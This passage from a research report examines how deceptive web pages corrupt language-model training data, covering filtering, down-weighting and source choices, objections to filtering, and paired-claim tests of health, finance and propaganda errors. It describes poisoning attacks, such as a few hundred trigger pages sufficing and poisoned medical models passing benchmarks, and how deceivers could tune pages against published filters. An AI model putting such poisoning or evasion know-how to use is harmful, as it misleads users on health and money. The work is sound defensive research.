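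The method's main weakness is that it filters by subject, so it removes honest text along with propaganda. An exiled journalist and a state newspaper use many of the same words about the war, so their articles probably end up in the same cluster. A history cluster could also include harmless pages about medieval trade. And if some propaganda survives in another cluster, very little honest Russian text will remain to offset it. The model may compensate with what it learns in other languages, but this is untested. Searching for the wording of known state articles, as Waight and colleagues did in Chinese, would remove far less honest text, though it would miss propaganda that nobody has identified.

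### Alternatives to removing pages

Removing pages with ordinary filters is cheap. The Olmo team spent about $11,300 on computing to run its rules and classifiers on a pool that began with 252.6 billion documents, which is less than five cents per million documents. The bigger drawback is that the filters also discard good text.

Down-weighting means including doubtful pages less often instead of deleting them. It suits a filter that makes many mistakes, because the model still sees some of the good pages that the filter wrongly flags. But it gives weak protection when the number of planted pages matters more than their share. If a builder keeps a quarter of 1,000 pages that contain a trigger phrase, 250 remain, which was enough for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Down-weighting everything on a subject also leaves the corrupted share of text on that subject unchanged.

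Graf and colleagues suggest down-weighting or flagging pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest removing comments before extraction, or comparing captures of the same page to find new comments. These measures target planted comments well, but comment sections and forums make up 8.3% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. Removing all comment sections and forums would lose patients' experiences and solutions to technical problems that people may have recorded nowhere else.

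A builder can also favour trusted sources, such as public health agencies and established newspapers. This avoids judging every page, but somebody has to choose the sources, and small websites lose out. It also does nothing about paper mills, and the builder may have to pay for text from publishers that refuse crawlers.

Checking claims against a reference, like the knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used for medical answers, is the only one of these methods that addresses whether a page is true. It is also the most expensive. At the $3.42 per thousand documents that Šuppa and colleagues paid for language model labels, processing the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication in Dolma 3 would cost about $33 million. If health makes up 6.5% of them, as it does in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, checking health alone would cost about $2 million. Both figures would be higher for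 whole pages than for short excerpts. A builder who can't afford to check everything may still be able to check the worst subjects, which is a strong argument for working domain by domain. The check would still miss misleading omissions like the one in the savings review.

### Objections to filtering

Filters have removed legitimate text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's word list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including harmless pages about sexual orientation. The list contains the word "sex", so it could also remove sex education pages. Mendu and colleagues give a similar example in which a filter rejects a suicide prevention article because it mentions self-harm.

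Builders can avoid the crudest mistakes by not using word lists to filter health pages, or by using a classifier that distinguishes discussing something from promoting it. But deception filters could easily create a similar problem by learning to treat informal English or personal blogs as signs of low credibility, which would penalise honest people who write that way. Builders should therefore check a random sample of the pages they remove and compare error rates across groups of writers.

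A harder objection is that someone has to decide what counts as propaganda. TildeOpen's developers could partly rely on public decisions by others, since the EU had banned certain outlets and its General Court upheld the ban. But the developers themselves chose which topics to delete. To keep out hostile text about LGBT people, they deleted the clusters on LGBT subjects, which may also have contained gay Russians' writing about their own lives. A government could use the same method to remove its critics' writing and call it foreign propaganda.

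Filtering rules based on publishers' behaviour are easier to defend than rules based on their opinions. A builder can remove articles that appear under several invented names, or websites that pretend to be local newspapers, without deciding who is right about a war. These rules would miss propaganda that a government publishes under its own name. Keeping some of that text may be better anyway, as long as the corpus contains enough from other sources.

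Deceivers can also adapt to the filters. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their sources and filtering tools, so anyone can test a page before posting it. Testing didn't help much with the comments they planted, but it would probably help more for someone who writes the whole page and so controls everything the filter checks.

Keeping filters secret would make this harder, but it would also stop outsiders from finding mistakes like those in C4. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and audit results while keeping some thresholds private. Builders can also rely more on signs that are hard to fake, such as a website's history over ten years of crawls. Many spammers care only about search rankings and won't bother to adapt, but GEO vendors might.

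The last objection is that a model trained without falsehoods may be worse at recognising them. Mendu and colleagues cite a 2024 warning that removing too much harmful text could make a model's output more toxic. That warning is about offensive language, and no experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to test the same idea with false claims.

The risk seems small for famous falsehoods. Among the Dolma documents that take a side on whether vaccines cause autism, 69% reject the claim. Even a perfect deception filter would keep these documents, so the model would still learn what the claim is and why it is wrong. The risk is more serious for an obscure fake cure that nobody has rebutted. After filtering, the model would have learned nothing about it and might be more easily misled by a page it found in a web search.

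Researchers could keep some false pages and label them as unreliable instead of deleting them. Wettig and colleagues mention work in which models performed better after training on pages that included information about their source, but that work did not test whether such labels help a model recognise deception. To test this, researchers could train three small models on the same health text, with the corrupted pages deleted for one, labelled for another and left unmarked for the third. They could then test how well each model identifies false claims, including some that appeared in those pages and some that didn't.

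## Testing models in the domains most at risk

Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders who suspect that deceptive pages have affected a model usually have to test its answers. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because they average over thousands of questions, most of which nobody has a reason to lie about.

### What an average score hides

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. But exams cover material that textbooks and thousands of honest web pages explain well, and they don't include questions such as whether a particular herbal capsule can replace insulin.

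An overall test score can hide a model's errors in the domains most at risk. Suppose a health test has 1,000 questions, and 20 of them are about products that sellers promote with false claims. A model that gets 95% of each kind right scores 95%. A second model does equally well on the other 980 questions but gets 12 of the 20 product questions wrong because deceptive pages misled it. It scores 93.9%, only about one point lower. Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models likewise did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

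### Promoted claims and control claims

A test for corruption should start with false claims that somebody actually promotes. A tester can collect these from sellers' pages, regulators' warnings, articles by GEO vendors, and state media. The best subjects to search are those where deceptive pages probably outnumber honest ones, such as obscure supplements and new cryptocurrencies.

Models make more mistakes on obscure subjects even when nobody has lied about those subjects, so the tester pairs each promoted claim with an equally obscure false claim that nobody profits from. If the promoted claim is that an extract of one rare moss lowers blood pressure, the control could be the false claim that another rare moss grows only on limestone. The tester can check that the two are equally obscure by counting the documents in an open corpus that mention each moss.

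The tester then asks about every claim in several wordings and, if possible, several languages. For its article *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to ask about each false story twice. One question was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

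Finally, the tester counts errors that favor the deceiver separately from other errors. If a model answers that the moss extract lowers blood pressure, the error helps the seller. An answer that the extract damages the kidneys would also be wrong, since there is no evidence for that either, but it wouldn't help any seller. The table shows what the results might look like.

| Invented results for 430 claims per group | Promoted claims | Control claims |
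|---|---|---|
| Rejects the false claim | 323 (75%) | 344 (80%) |
| Accepts the false claim | 43 (10%) | 22 (5%) |
| Makes a different error | 30 (7%) | 30 (7%) |
| Declines to answer | 34 (8%) | 34 (8%) |

The gap between 10% and 5% is the sign of corruption. The model makes other errors about as often in one group as in the other, and the same is true of declining to answer, which suggests that it knows both groups about equally well. Ignorance therefore probably doesn't explain the 21 extra false claims it accepts.

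The gap could still have causes other than deliberate corruption. Sellers write their claims to sound plausible, while a tester's invented claim about limestone may sound odd. To correct for this, the tester could have people who don't know the subject rate how believable each claim is, and match the pairs on that too. People also repeat false claims sincerely, as many parents have about vaccines. Testing a third group of claims, popular myths that nobody profits from, would show how much of the gap comes from repetition alone.

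### How many claims a test needs

The number of claims needed in each group depends on the two error rates, *p* and *q*, that the tester wants to tell apart:

*claims per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power at 80%, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For error rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 claims per group. Larger effects need far fewer claims, so about 70 per group would be enough if deceptive pages raised the error rate to 20%.

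Asking about the same claim in three wordings adds less information than asking about three separate claims, because a model that gets one wording wrong will often get the others wrong too. If answers to different wordings have a correlation of 0.5, three wordings give about as much information as 1.5 separate claims, so the tester would need about 290 claims per group instead of 430.

Comparing domains takes more claims than testing one. Suppose the error rates in health are 10% for promoted claims and 5% for controls, while both rates in finance are 5%. Showing that the gap is larger in health would take about 730 claims in each of the four groups. Running the questions takes little effort, but establishing the truth about nearly 3,000 obscure claims would take almost 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

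### What the model learned and what it looked up

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so an error may come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved rather than from its training data. To find out which, the tester asks the same model the same questions with search off and then on.

| Search off | Search on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim | Accepts the claim | The model learned it, and searching didn't correct it |
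| Accepts the claim | Rejects the claim | The model learned it, but searching corrected it |
| Rejects the claim or declines | Accepts the claim | A page in the search results misled the model |

Answers vary between attempts, so the tester should ask each question several times. If an error appears only when search is on, the tester can save the pages the model read, remove those that support the false claim, and ask again with the rest. If the model now gives the right answer, the removed pages were probably the cause. Luo and Chen did the reverse, planting recommendations in saved pages.

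Claims that first appeared after a model's training data ends provide a check on the method, because the model can't have learned them. If it accepts them with search off, it is guessing or going along with the wording of the question. The tester can subtract the rate at which the model accepts these claims from the rate for older claims.

Researchers can also compare a finished model with its base model, which has been through pretraining but no later training. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so they can test it with the swapped-name comparison that Graf and colleagues used for rival brands. If the base model favours the promoted brand but the finished model doesn't, later training has removed or at least hidden the preference, as it mostly did in Graf and colleagues' two largest models.

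This comparison works for open models, but most leading companies don't release base versions of their best models. Outsiders can test only the finished models, in which later training may have hidden some of the corruption.

### Tests of false news stories

NewsGuard's recurring audit of chatbots is the best-known test that uses false claims deceivers really promote. Each round covers ten claims and, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), uses neutral, leading and malicious prompts, as NewsGuard's Pravda test does. The average failure rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The January 2026 edition of the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard repeated the test in May but shares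 the results only with people who request the report.

The monitor can show that chatbots repeat propaganda, but not that corrupted training data is the reason, because it has no control claims and the chatbots can search the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that AI companies gave their chatbots web access between the 2024 and 2025 audits, so the rise could have come entirely from pages the chatbots looked up.

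The monitor is also too small to compare individual chatbots. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude failed 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%. Each chatbot answered 30 prompts, three for each of ten claims, so Claude failed on three and Gemini on five. A chatbot with a true failure rate from about 3% to 26% could easily get three wrong. At ten new claims a quarter, NewsGuard would need more than ten years to collect 430 claims.

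In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The test covered slightly more false claims than NewsGuard's own test. It used no malicious prompts, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which gives its test something close to a control. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. Chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. This is good evidence that chatbots aren't making matters worse for people who would otherwise search. The test provides little evidence about training data, because all the chatbots had web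 access and the oldest story dated from December 2025.

### Health and finance benchmarks

OpenAI's HealthBench is a leading test of medical advice. It consists of 5,000 conversations with patients or health workers, graded against 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard*. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% in 2025. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* lists a top score of 57.0 in June 2026, for a GPT-5.6 model. The newer score adjusts for answer length, so the two aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol leads on a version for clinical work with 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*.

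HealthBench is closer to real use than an exam, but a model can lose points for many reasons, such as poor communication or failing to send someone to hospital, so a score of 57 doesn't show whether it lost any for recommending a useless supplement. A researcher could select the conversations about treatments that somebody sells and regrade the answers for errors that would benefit the seller. There may be too few of these conversations to estimate the error rate precisely.

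Finance has benchmarks too, but they mostly test how well models do professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including finance and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall. Each field has only about 19 tasks on average, so even a large difference between fields could be due to chance. Another benchmark, τ³-Banking, tests whether AI agents can solve bank customers' problems using the bank's own documents.

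A model could do well on both and still recommend a fraudulent broker, because neither is designed to test that. As of early December 2026, no finance benchmark appears to test models on claims that scammers or affiliate marketers promote. This is the biggest gap in existing tests, because financial deception is so hard to find in the corpus itself.

### AA-Omniscience and the difference between ignorance and corruption

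*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closest to comparing a model's errors across subjects. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Models answer without search or other tools, so the test measures only what they have learned. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

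The test's hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

*hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)*

The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists rates as low as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in November as 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers.

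The rate is the share of questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, so it can be high even when the model gives few wrong answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. One that gets 75 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 80%, with the same number of wrong answers. Errors as a share of all questions are therefore a better measure when looking for corruption.

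Artificial Analysis reports results by subject, though it has no separate category for politics. It shows these results only on a colour scale that runs from the worst model to the best within each subject, so someone comparing domains can see which models are strongest in health but not whether a given model is worse at health than at law.

More importantly, the questions come from authoritative sources and ask for exact facts that only an expert would know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. Nobody makes money if a model answers 28.0, so that error is a sign of missing knowledge rather than adversarial corruption.

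Training models to decline instead of guessing could remove many ordinary errors but leave in place false claims learned from corrupted data, because a model that has learned a seller's false claim isn't guessing and may not decline. If so, a low hallucination rate wouldn't show that a model is free of corruption. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a paired test on Gemini 4 Argon would be a good place to start.

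### Leaked questions and published corrections

Any test becomes less useful once its questions are public. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google updated some of its responses. Repeating the same questions would probably show an improvement even if the products still failed on similar stories.

AA-Omniscience keeps 90% of its questions private to guard against memorisation. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is no sign that models have memorised the public ones.

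Tests of false claims can overestimate a model, because a claim usually enters a tester's list after somebody has debunked it. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve models' answers. A model might therefore do well on famous false claims and badly on those that no fact-checker has noticed. A published correction doesn't always help, though. The British charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them. A tester should include claims taken straight from sellers' pages and keep the corrections private until the test is over.

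### Refusals

A chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a false claim, so refusals can make a model look better informed than it is. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over that year, the share of all responses that repeated false claims nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%. Counting only the questions chatbots answered, the rise was much smaller, from 26% to 35%. The questions they refused in 2024 may have been the hardest, in which case the real increase was even smaller.

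NewsGuard has also counted refusals as failures. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), which audits chatbots in seven languages, reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but these rates include questions that the chatbots didn't answer. A chatbot that refused every question in Russian would have a failure rate of 100% without repeating any propaganda. Refusals therefore need their own row in the results, as in the table above.

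### Disputed answers

A paired test needs claims that are clearly false, but in politics people often disagree about what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions. About 36% of their answers on elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". More than half therefore failed only on bias or source selection, which are much more open to dispute.

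Political tests are more reliable when they ask about events, such as which army shelled a monastery. Even then, an answer can be partly right, as when Meta AI treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as real reporting but said later in its answer that it had found no official confirmation. NPR handled such cases by checking whether an answer began correctly, analysed the claim accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It called an answer "muddled" if it passed only some of these checks. Comparing answers to the same question in two languages, as Waight and colleagues did, requires no agreed answer.

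### Graders that share the false belief

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most large tests use a language model as the grader. AA-Omniscience uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did, and *HealthBench* also uses a model. If the grader was trained on the same deceptive pages as the model it is grading, it may mark a seller's claim as correct.

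A grader's own false beliefs distort a paired test more than ordinary carelessness does, because they affect only the promoted claims. Suppose a model accepts 10% of promoted claims and 5% of controls, but the grader shares the false belief in four out of ten promoted cases and so misses the error. The measured rates are then 6% and 5%. Detecting that gap would take over 8,000 claims per group, so a test with 430 would almost certainly miss the corruption.

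Giving the grader a correct answer to compare against, as AA-Omniscience does, should prevent most of these mistakes. The tester can check this by writing answers that repeat the sellers' claims, mixing them in with the model's answers, and counting how many the grader passes. People should also grade a random sample from each group without knowing which claims somebody profits from.
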